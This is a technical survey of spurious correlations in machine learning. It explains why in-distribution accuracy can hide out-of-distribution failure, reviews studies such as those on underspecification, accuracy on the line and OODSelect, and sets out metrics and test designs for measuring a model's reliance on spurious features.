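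The evidence for deep networks is suggestive. Zhang and colleagues padded CIFAR-10 pictures with red pixels unrelated to the class, and visualisations of a trained ResNet's features clearly changed colour. They also trained new networks to copy the internal features of pretrained models such as CLIP, which was trained on a very large set of captioned images and performs well under distribution shift. The copies did about as well as the originals on ID data. On OOD versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap between ordinary networks and the pretrained models, after accounting for ID accuracy, and they did even worse on photographs from wildlife cameras.

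Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this shortfall, because any in the original's features should hurt both the original and the copy. But the copy was trained only on ID images. If nearly all the cows in those images stand on grass, grass predicts the original's response to a cow almost as well as it predicts the label "cow", so the copy can learn to reproduce that response partly from the grass. The copy would then fail on images of cows on beaches that the original handles correctly, because of an ordinary spurious correlation between the background and the features it was trained to match.

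## Why can high in-distribution accuracy hide the failure?

### The arithmetic of an average

Accuracy on a test set is an average over its aligned and its conflicting examples. Let a be a model's accuracy on aligned examples and c its accuracy on conflicting ones. If a share q of the test set is aligned, the model scores

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,c$$

On in-distribution data, q equals p, the correlation strength of the training data. When p is close to 1, c has almost no influence on the score.

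The obesity classifier of Nagarajan and colleagues, trained with p = 0.983, scored 99.5% on aligned test cases and 57.2% on conflicting ones. On a test set with the training proportions, it would score about 98.8%. Eliminating every error on conflicting cases would raise that score by only 0.7 points, to 99.5%. Before Nagarajan and colleagues biased the sample, the public transport feature agreed with the label about 47% of the time. With that mix, their classifier would score about 77%.

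A high ID accuracy A does put some limit on the damage. In the worst case every error falls on a conflicting example, which gives

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.983, a model with 98.8% ID accuracy could have anywhere from 28% to 100% accuracy on conflicting examples. Once the ID error rate reaches 1 − p, that accuracy could be as low as 0%. For example, with p = 0.9, a model with 90% ID accuracy may get every conflicting example wrong.

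Small test sets make the failure even harder to detect. Nagarajan and colleagues held out 729 people for testing. With the training proportions, a sample of that size would contain about 12 conflicting cases, and the classifier would get about 5 of them wrong. The standard error of its overall accuracy would be 0.4 points, so the 0.7-point gap is less than two standard errors. Reporting worst-group accuracy avoids averaging the conflicting cases with the rest, but it requires knowing which feature defines the groups.

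### Validation data that share the correlation

Developers usually hold out a random part of their data as a validation set and use it to choose models, settings and stopping times. A random split keeps the correlation between background and label equally strong in the training and validation sets, so a model that relies on the background does as well on the validation set as that correlation allows.

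If the core feature is noisy, validation on in-distribution (ID) data favours a model that also uses the spurious feature, even though that model does worse under shift. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, the rule that used both features was more accurate than the core-only rule on ID data, but less accurate once the spurious feature's correlation with the label reversed. A larger validation set from the same source would only make it more certain that the combined rule is chosen.

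If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, classifiers that rely on the spurious feature to different degrees can have the same validation accuracy. In the four-point data set, every linear classifier with $0 \le w_{\text{sp}}B < w_{\text{core}}$ scores 100% on ID data. The spurious-feature scale at which such a classifier starts to fail can be barely above the training scale or infinite.

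Training accuracy is also a poor guide to when to stop training. Nagarajan and colleagues also made two versions of the obesity data by duplicating examples to raise the aligned share to 75% or 85%. The max-margin classifier ignores the transport feature in both. They ran gradient descent for up to 10,000 passes through the data, far more than it needed to fit every example. The weight on the transport feature was still shrinking slowly long after the training error reached zero, and it shrank more slowly in the more skewed version.

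Validation data from a different distribution can help, but only if they resemble the test data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compares ways of choosing a model that must handle combinations of attributes absent from training. On average, choosing by in-distribution validation accuracy gave test accuracies 9.26% below the best reached during training. This still usually worked better than choosing by accuracy on one held-out combination, perhaps because one new combination doesn't represent the others well.

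### Models that tie in distribution and differ outside it

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out ID data. When those models behave differently on other data, arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which behaviour the developer gets. They contrast this with structural failure, in which the most accurate ID model has to use a spurious feature. Retrained copies of a model should all be affected in much the same way by structural failure, but should differ from one another when the pipeline is underspecified.

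To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on artificially corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

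| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Average accuracy also hides disagreement on individual images. Two copies had nearly identical accuracy on ObjectNet but gave different answers on 51% of its pictures, compared with 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

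D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of variation in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. In language models, reliance on gender stereotypes also varied with the seed.

These experiments show that ID accuracy doesn't determine OOD behaviour, but they don't show that spurious features caused the differences. Nobody planted a feature in the training data, and a corrupted image changes in many ways at once. Among the ResNet-50 copies, ID accuracy didn't reliably predict accuracy on corrupted images, but the copies' ImageNet accuracies differed only by about as much as random errors would produce, which left almost no ID variation to predict from. The result is different among models with very different ID accuracies.

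### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision Transformers, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

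For many shifts, the points fell on a nearly straight line. The share of variance that the line explained (R²) was 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for a similar re-collection of ImageNet, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training images. OOD accuracy was lower than ID accuracy but almost perfectly predictable from it. Longer training, more data or a different model size moved a model along the line.

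Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, where models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, the R² between ID and OOD accuracy was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

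Many researchers took the positive linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. They reasoned that if models gained ID accuracy by learning features that fail elsewhere, the more accurate models should do worse on OOD data.

Miller and colleagues' own theory of the line shows where this argument is weak. Their inputs are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The shift changes the mean from μ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

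$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. If Δ is chosen at random, independently of the classifier, the second term is usually at most about a constant times $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it becomes negligible in high dimensions.

A spurious feature violates this assumption, because training has put weight on the direction that later changes. If Δ points against the spurious feature, the second term becomes $-\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{w_{\text{sp}}}{\|\theta\|}$, which does not shrink as d grows. If every model puts the same share of its weight on the background, this term is the same for all of them, and the points still form a perfect line, but a lower one. The line breaks only if models differ in how much they rely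 on the background, so a straight line does not rule out heavy reliance on it.

### Inverse patterns

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies had missed these inverse correlations because of their choice of models. For example, a large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness on any data set.

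Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the creators of Camelyon17 had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers trained for longer tended to have slightly higher in-distribution accuracy and lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for being sensitive to the same features. These covered a much wider range. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, which suggests that, past some point, further ID gains came from features that did not transfer. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the pattern vanished, leaving a vertical band of models with similar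 ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy.

On four of five other data sets, higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to some degree. On Waterbirds, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different points in training, so stopping at the best ID validation accuracy sacrificed some OOD accuracy. Researchers who keep only the models with the best ID accuracy cannot discover such a trade-off.

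The reversal requires only a simple linear model. In the earlier regression example, let the noise in $X_2$ have standard deviation 1 in training and s at test time. The mean squared error of least squares is then

$$\frac{1+s^2}{4}$$

Once s exceeds 1.73, this is worse than the error of the rule that uses only $X_1$, which stays at 1.0. Teney and colleagues state a theorem of this kind for any number of features. (Their printed formula for the OOD loss uses coefficients fitted to the OOD data, and with those an extra feature could never do harm. The argument needs the coefficients from training.)

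Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often reversals happen. Their most striking plots depend on classifiers trained to differ from one another, which few developers would do.

### Label noise and memorisation

Even when the data contain spurious features, models with higher in-distribution accuracy often have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that adding wrong training labels can reverse this correlation, provided the models memorise them.

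Their first test used a version of Colored MNIST with varying amounts of label noise. They trained small networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less strongly linked to the class. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with a lot of noise, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

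The second test used satellite images in which geographic region correlated with the label. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks, some with label noise at a probability of 0.5 and some without. Among networks that fitted all their training labels, the slope was negative with noise and positive without it. It was also positive, though weaker, among networks that trained on noisy labels but did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early. In these data, a spurious correlation was therefore not enough to reverse the slope, though further experiments suggested it was necessary.

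The mechanism resembles the memorised noise in the work of Puli and colleagues. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details of the example that have nothing to do with its class. Suppose a linear model uses m such nuisance features, each with a weight of size between τ and M. At test time each feature shifts by a random amount with spread σ, and the average shift is against the model's weights, with strength γ. If C is the highest score the model gives any example, and C is no more than τγm, the probability that a positively classified example changes to negative is at least

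$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{(\tau\gamma m - C)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2m}$$

The average shift lowers the score by at least $\tau\gamma m$, while the random part grows only like $\sqrt{m}$, so the error becomes almost certain as $m$ increases.

More training data can make OOD failure worse. At a fixed rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and a model that memorises them all uses more nuisance features. In simulations with a linear model, adding data always raised ID accuracy, but with noisy labels it lowered OOD accuracy. The theorem assumes that the shift opposes the model's weights, so it describes a possible failure, which may not be typical.

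### Searching for the hidden reversal

Average OOD accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some of the images falls. Suppose that, as models improve, accuracy rises from 60% to 90% on 70% of OOD images but drops from 60% to 40% on the other 30%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 60% to 75%.

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) examined images individually and collected 1,000, 100 from each CIFAR-10 class, on which more accurate networks tended to do worse. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these images fell by about 20 points. They selected the images using one architecture. A second architecture showed the same decline, but pretrained networks did not.

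Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a search for the largest possible subset. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a table that records whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly. It gives each example a selection weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

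$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second pushes the number of selected examples towards a chosen size S. The method changes only which OOD examples are selected, so the models and their ID accuracies stay the same.

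Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set, varying the architecture, settings and pretraining. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or below as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset they found for each data set, along with correlations from their detailed results. The last column is for an equal number of the examples that models most often got wrong.

| OOD data | Models | Subset (share of OOD data) | Correlation, all data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, most misclassified |
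|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 710 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 4,200 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
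| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 2,980 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS (sketches) | 2,804 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The chest X-rays are the most striking case. Models were trained on four collections to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested on a fifth collection from another institution. In the plotted results, the correlation is 0.86 on all OOD images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The detailed results give −0.46 for the same size, with a standard error of 0.14, and −0.83 for 50,000 images. In PACS, by contrast, only small subsets of the sketches showed a reversal, and the correlation was zero by 750 sketches.

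The pictures the method selected from Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset of Beery and colleagues, included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. Those it left out looked more like the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight.

### Does a hand-picked subset prove anything?

Anyone who searches thousands of images for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse may find one by luck. Miller and colleagues had already pointed out that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, and OODSelect does something very similar.

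Salaudeen and colleagues used different models to select the images and to test the result. They divided the models at random, with 60% for selection, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final correlations. The reversal also appeared in the test models, which is their best evidence that it did not come from chance errors of the selection models. Because a random division puts closely related models on both sides, they also tried keeping each architecture family on one side of the split. For chest X-rays, the reversal became weaker but remained.

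Random subsets of the sizes in the table kept correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, which shows that a smaller sample does not cause a reversal by itself. This comparison is less informative because the objection concerns how the images were chosen rather than how many.

Subsets of the most misclassified images can be used to check whether OODSelect merely finds difficult images. Salaudeen and colleagues report correlations near zero for these subsets. This is almost inevitable for the smallest ones, because accuracy doesn't vary between models if every model gets every image wrong. Somewhat larger subsets do show moderate negative correlations, such as −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays. OODSelect reached −0.98 at that size, so difficulty explains only part of its result.

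Outliers are a more serious problem for two of the data sets. Salaudeen and colleagues checked their findings with rank correlation, which a few extreme models cannot dominate, and concluded that the findings did not change. That is true for the X-rays, comments and wildlife pictures. But for hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so the reversal there probably depends on a few unusual models.

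A correlation also measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep, so the reversal on the subset, which is 77% of the images, may involve only a small loss of accuracy. Accuracy on all the X-rays rises with ID accuracy, so the 16,433 images outside the subset must gain more correct answers than the 55,000 inside it lose. On average, then, accuracy on the subset can fall by at most 0.3 points for every point gained on the rest.

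A reversal can also occur without a spurious feature. Kaplun and colleagues show a picture of a Dalmatian with a football. Only the better networks recognise the ball, which leads them away from the label "Dalmatian". Wrong test labels have the same effect. In a task with two classes, a model that classifies 90% of images correctly will disagree with 90% of the wrong labels, while a weaker model that classifies 60% correctly will disagree with only 60% of them. Kaplun and colleagues therefore removed pictures that a strong pretrained model misclassified. The most-misclassified subsets may still contain wrong labels, because weak models agree with many wrong labels by chance.

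Salaudeen and colleagues also report better evidence against wrong labels as the cause of the reversal. They tested vision-language models, which can classify images from a written description without training on the task. On the selected examples, these models showed positive correlations, from 0.62 for VLCS to 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. If wrong labels had caused the reversal, the better vision-language models should have done worse on these examples too. The reversal therefore seems to depend on training with the ID data, as the spurious-feature explanation predicts. But as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge, these models may have been trained on the same public images.

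The objection still mostly applies to new images. The final test used models that had been held back, but selection and testing used the same images. Predicting failures at another hospital would require a rule for recognising which new X-rays belong in the subset. Some attributes, including sex, race and certain pleural conditions, were significantly more or less common in a selected subset than in the full data, but these differences don't provide such a rule. Automatically generated descriptions of the selected photographs were inconsistent.

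Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of the paper that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation, and in the abstract of the conference version that it "can be" one. Their evidence supports "can be".

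## How is the failure measured?

Ordinary test data may not reveal the failure, so a tester has to vary the spurious feature while keeping the rest of the input fixed. The tester then plots accuracy against the feature's scale, separately for examples where the feature agrees with the label and examples where it conflicts, and compares these curves with those of a model trained on data without the correlation.

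### Setting up the test

The tester first names a suspected feature and checks that it predicts the label on its own. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photographs from nine classes after removing the object from every picture. The networks still classified about 40–50% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds carried plenty of information about the class. This result does not establish whether a network uses that information when the object is also visible.

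To test whether a model relies on a spurious feature, the tester changes only that feature. Adding a line or a patch to an image is easy, but swapping the background requires cutting out the object. The Waterbirds dataset includes pixel-level outlines of its birds, which *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses for some of its comparisons. Xiao and colleagues had to find the outlines with an algorithm, and they removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

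Cutting and pasting can lower accuracy by itself, for example through rough edges. Xiao and colleagues therefore made two edited versions of the test pictures. In one, each object has a background from another picture of the same class, and in the other, a background from a random class. They call the difference in accuracy between the two the BG-Gap. Their results for ResNet-50 show why the same-class version matters:

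| Training data | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random background | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-class pictures | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

Comparing only the original pictures with those with random backgrounds would make the two networks appear to rely on backgrounds about equally, with drops of 20.7 and 19.9 points.

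Next, the tester shows every test object with an aligned and with a conflicting feature, each at several scales that include the training scale. Kinds of background have no obvious scale, unlike brightness, so Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built one from the weight vectors that image classifiers assign to each class. The distance between an object and a background is one minus the cosine similarity between the object's class and the class the background came from, standardised and averaged over ten networks. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as this distance grew, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the furthest. The curves had different shapes when they used distances based on a dictionary or on text descriptions, so the choice of scale affects the result. The classifier-based scale also measures how badly a background fits the object rather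 than the feature's magnitude.

Finally, the measurement needs a control model with the same architecture and training settings, trained on data without the correlation. If the control also loses accuracy when the feature grows stronger, that part of the loss has a cause other than the learned correlation. Xiao and colleagues trained such a model on images with random backgrounds, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across five test sets whose images contained the correct object.

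### Measures for classifiers

The accuracies below are invented. They are for a cow-and-camel classifier trained with correlation strength p = 0.9 at scale 1, and a control model trained with p = 0.5. Each column has the same number of test pictures.

| Test scale | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Control, aligned | Control, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
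| 1 | 99% | 97% | 84% | 76% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% | 66% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 44% | 36% | 91% | 88% |

Let $A(B')$ be the accuracy on aligned pictures at test scale $B'$ and $C(B')$ the accuracy on conflicting ones. For the classifier, A is 98%, 99% and 99% at the three scales, and C is 80%, 60% and 40%.

**The ID–OOD gap** is the accuracy on familiar data minus the accuracy on shifted data. If a share q of the shifted test set is aligned, it equals

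$$\big[pA(B) + (1-p)C(B)\big] - \big[qA(B') + (1-q)C(B')\big]$$

The invented classifier has an ID accuracy of 96.2%. At scale 2, its gap is 1.1 points if 90% of the test pictures are aligned, 16.7 points if half are, and 36.2 points if none are. The gap therefore depends heavily on the share of aligned pictures the tester chose, and it doesn't show what caused the errors.

**Worst-group accuracy** removes the dependence on the mix by taking the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label y and spurious feature a:

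$$\min_{y,\,a}\ \text{acc}(y,a)$$

Here the worst group is always the camels on grass, with accuracies of 76%, 54% and 36%. Low worst-group accuracy can also mean that the group is hard for reasons unrelated to the background, such as camels that are small or partly hidden. Papers usually report an average alongside it, but compute that average differently. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) weights every group equally, while *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) weights the Waterbirds groups by their share of the training data. At scale 2, the average here would be 79.5% with the first method and 95.1% with the second.

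**The aligned–conflicting gap** at a given scale is $A(B') - C(B')$. For the invented classifier, it grows from 18 to 39 to 59 points. Subtracting the control model's gaps of 0, 1 and 3 points leaves 18, 38 and 56 points that could be due to the training correlation. The gap does not measure harm that affects both groups equally, such as when a brighter line makes every picture harder to recognise.

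**The failure threshold** belongs to a single conflicting example. If $\hat y_i(B')$ is the model's prediction for example i at scale $B'$, the threshold is

$$B^*_i = \min\{B' : \hat y_i(B') \ne y_i\}$$

If examples stay misclassified once they have failed, $C(B')$ is the share of examples whose threshold lies above $B'$, so the conflicting curve gives the whole distribution of thresholds. The median threshold is where the curve crosses 50%. Linear interpolation between scales 2 and 3 puts it at 2.5 times the training scale. The median does not show the spread, and a fifth of the conflicting pictures already fail at scale 1. The control model also misclassifies 6% of these, so some would fail with any background, and their thresholds do not measure the effect of the spurious feature.

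With more than two classes, a wrong prediction need not be the class associated with the spurious feature. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, measures how often the prediction matches the background's class, and calls this the background-follow rate. The rate should exclude aligned examples, whose background matches their own class, because a correct answer on them also counts as following the background. In one of Hidayat's tests, accuracy was 88.4% and the follow rate was 16.3%. These add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the examples were aligned, and even a perfect classifier would have a follow rate at least that high on that test set.

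None of these measures shows what happens inside the model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on very different mechanisms, though they concede that current methods for inspecting mechanisms are often unreliable. Bersch and colleagues found wrong predictions in a vision Transformer for which many separate patches of the image still indicated the correct object. The network had detected the object but had not carried that evidence into its answer, which accuracy alone does not show.

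### Growth of squared error in regression

For a regression model, the tester can shift the spurious variable of every test example by +d and then by −d, keep the labels fixed, and calculate

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{MSE}(d) + \text{MSE}(-d) - 2\,\text{MSE}(0)}{2d^2}$$

For a linear model, κ is exactly $w_{\text{sp}}^2$. Shifting in both directions cancels a term that a shift in one direction would add if the model's errors did not average zero. In the earlier example, where least squares predicts $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, the error rises from 0.5 to 25.5 at d = 10, so κ is 0.25, the square of the spurious feature's weight of one half. If κ stays constant as d grows, the model is extrapolating in a straight line, and if κ shrinks, the output is levelling off.

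The value of κ depends on units, so it is a million times larger for a variable in metres than for the same variable in millimetres. If $X_2$ causes Y, keeping the labels fixed is wrong, so κ would count a correct response as an error.

### Feature strength

The measures so far test one feature at a time. A score proposed on the online forum LessWrong instead ranks features by how readily a classifier learns them. The experimenter trains a classifier on texts in which two features always occur together, for example Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other. The test texts are Spanish prose and English code, which force the classifier to follow either the language or the type of text. The feature difference Δ(f, g) is the log-odds of following f rather than g, averaged over the two kinds of test text. The proposal is that every feature has a single strength s such that

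$$\Delta(f,g) \approx s_f - s_g$$

much as a chess player's rating predicts results against other players. Strength in this sense describes the classifier's preference and is different from the feature scale B.

The experimenter combined 37 text features into 663 pairs, then fine-tuned the whole of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and separately trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. Feature strengths fitted without a given pair predicted which of its two features would win in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

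For probes there is a simple reason why one number per feature might be enough. Let $\delta_f$ be the change in the average activation when feature f is present, and suppose that the effects of two features add up. A probe that compares the class averages has weights $\delta_f + \delta_g$. On a text with f but without g, its score relative to the midpoint is

$$(\delta_f + \delta_g)\cdot\frac{\delta_f - \delta_g}{2} = \frac{\|\delta_f\|^2 - \|\delta_g\|^2}{2}$$

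The cross terms cancel, so the probe relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more. This explains fine-tuning less well, because fine-tuned models relied on some features, such as a planted random string, far more often than their effect on the activations would suggest.

A single score cannot represent all the results. The fine-tuned classifier learned mood when confident texts were happy and hesitant ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs gave nearly every text the same label. The score also comes from training data with no conflicting examples, and it does not predict a failure threshold. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence of a text into a lie, moved fine-tuned classifiers towards that feature by an average of 3.7 units of log-odds,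 but moved probes by only 0.22. Language models wrote most of the texts. The experimenter thought the overall story had around an 80% chance of being correct, but also thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong.

### When the change does more than intended

A feature added to a picture can cover part of the object. In one CIFAR-10 test, Nagarajan and colleagues replaced the pixels along lines through the middle of each picture with the value 0.5 + 0.5B or 0.5 − 0.5B, depending on the class. The lines hide the same pixels whatever the value of B, and at B = 0 they are grey and carry no information about the class. The picture with grey lines is therefore a better baseline than the untouched one.

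Pixel values also have a maximum. If it is 1, adding 0.6 to a pixel of 0.7 raises it by only 0.3, and the accuracy curve can flatten because the feature has stopped growing. Rescaling the whole colour channel, as Nagarajan and colleagues did for the brightened line, avoids this.

Normalisation can undo a change to the feature. Many systems subtract each picture's average brightness and divide by the spread of its brightness values, which exactly cancels a uniform brightening. A brighter line survives, but it increases the spread, so the division also makes the object fainter. Testers should therefore measure the feature's scale in the network's input, after normalisation.

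### Novelty and reliance

Testing a model on new backgrounds measures both whether it relied on the old ones and whether it can handle unfamiliar input. Hidayat separated these effects using MNIST digits drawn as black silhouettes on CIFAR-10 photographs. In training, each digit class had its own N background photographs. One test reassigned these photographs to other digits, and another used photographs the network had never seen.

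With N = 4, an ensemble of eight small networks scored 42.1% on the reassigned backgrounds and 67.6% on the unseen ones, so a familiar but misleading background lowered accuracy more than an unfamiliar one. A network trained and tested on digits without backgrounds scored about 94%, so the digits were easy to recognise. The comparison between the two background tests is imperfect because an unseen photograph is new and also belongs to no class.

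Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained some networks to classify faces by gender, with hair colour as the feature to ignore, and others to classify coloured digits. The table gives average accuracy on shifted data, with accuracy on familiar data in brackets.

| Change at test time | Faces | Coloured digits |
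|---|---|---|
| New colours | 87.8% (97.9%) | 37.9% (93.9%) |
| Familiar colours, reassigned to other classes | 28.3% (99.1%) | 0.3% (97.6%) |
| Both | 67.7% (97.0%) | 20.9% (96.7%) |

The digit networks lost 56 points when tested on new colours, although colour had not predicted the label in their training data. A researcher who tested only new colours would have attributed the drop to a spurious correlation that did not exist. Combining new colours with reassignment did less harm than reassigning familiar colours, as in Hidayat's experiment.

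One way to separate the effect of novelty from reliance on the background is to place new photographs of familiar backgrounds, such as grass and sand, behind both cows and camels. Novelty then affects the aligned and conflicting pictures about equally, so the gap between them mostly reflects reliance on the background.

The same problem arises when testers use Waterbirds on models that never trained on it. *SpurLens* (2025) warns that multimodal language models may make mistakes because its pasted pictures look artificial. The models it tested did show significant gaps between pictures with and without the helpful background.

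### Groups that miss the real correlation

Worst-group accuracy and the aligned–conflicting gap both depend on labels for the spurious feature, and these can be wrong. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) found Waterbirds images labelled "water background" that show heavy vegetation or sand. A training method that used automatically inferred groups did better than one that used the official labels, even though the official labels also defined the test groups. The paper attributes this to errors in the official labels, which is plausible but untested.

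If a share e of each group belongs in the other, the measured gap is 1 − 2e times the true gap. With e = 0.1, the 39-point gap at scale 2 in the invented example would appear as about 31 points. Accurate labels can also describe the wrong feature. In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the annotations in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations present. The blue and green pictures of cats and dogs are an extreme case, because grouping them by colour and animal would show no correlation in the training data.

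### How many conflicting examples are enough?

If a model gets a share C of n conflicting examples right, the 95% interval around that accuracy is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{n}}$$

A measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way with 100 conflicting examples and about 30 points with 10, so with 10 examples the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. *ExMap* (2024) explains that the test groups in Waterbirds were made more balanced than the training groups for this reason.

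Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 60% on each of four groups, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 55% with 100 test examples per group and about 44% with 10.

Using the same pictures at every scale makes comparisons more precise. Suppose accuracy on 100 conflicting pictures falls from 80% to 60% because 20 classifications change from right to wrong and none change from wrong to right. The standard error of the drop is then 4 percentage points, compared with 6.3 with a different set of 100 pictures at each scale.

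Results vary between training runs, and testing on more pictures does not remove this variation. Hidayat repeated each main experiment on five generated data sets, with four random starting points for each set. With N = 8, using eight networks instead of one improved accuracy by 17.1 points, but the 95% interval was wide, from 8.4 to 26.8 points.

### Choosing models on shifted validation data

The result depends partly on the choice of validation data. In the invented example, the classifier that relies on the background would score higher than the control on ID validation data, at 96.2% against 94%. The control would score higher on a validation set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pictures, at 94% against 89%.

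The Waterbirds validation set has the same shift as its test set. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the birds in the training set have the matching background, while the validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between land and water. A developer who tunes a method on that validation set is therefore using information about the shift, even if the method itself never uses group labels. Nguyen and colleagues criticise such validation sets as unrealistic, since a developer in practice may not know what shift to expect. A fair comparison gives every method, including ERM, the same validation data and the same amount of tuning, and also reports results for models selected on ID data.

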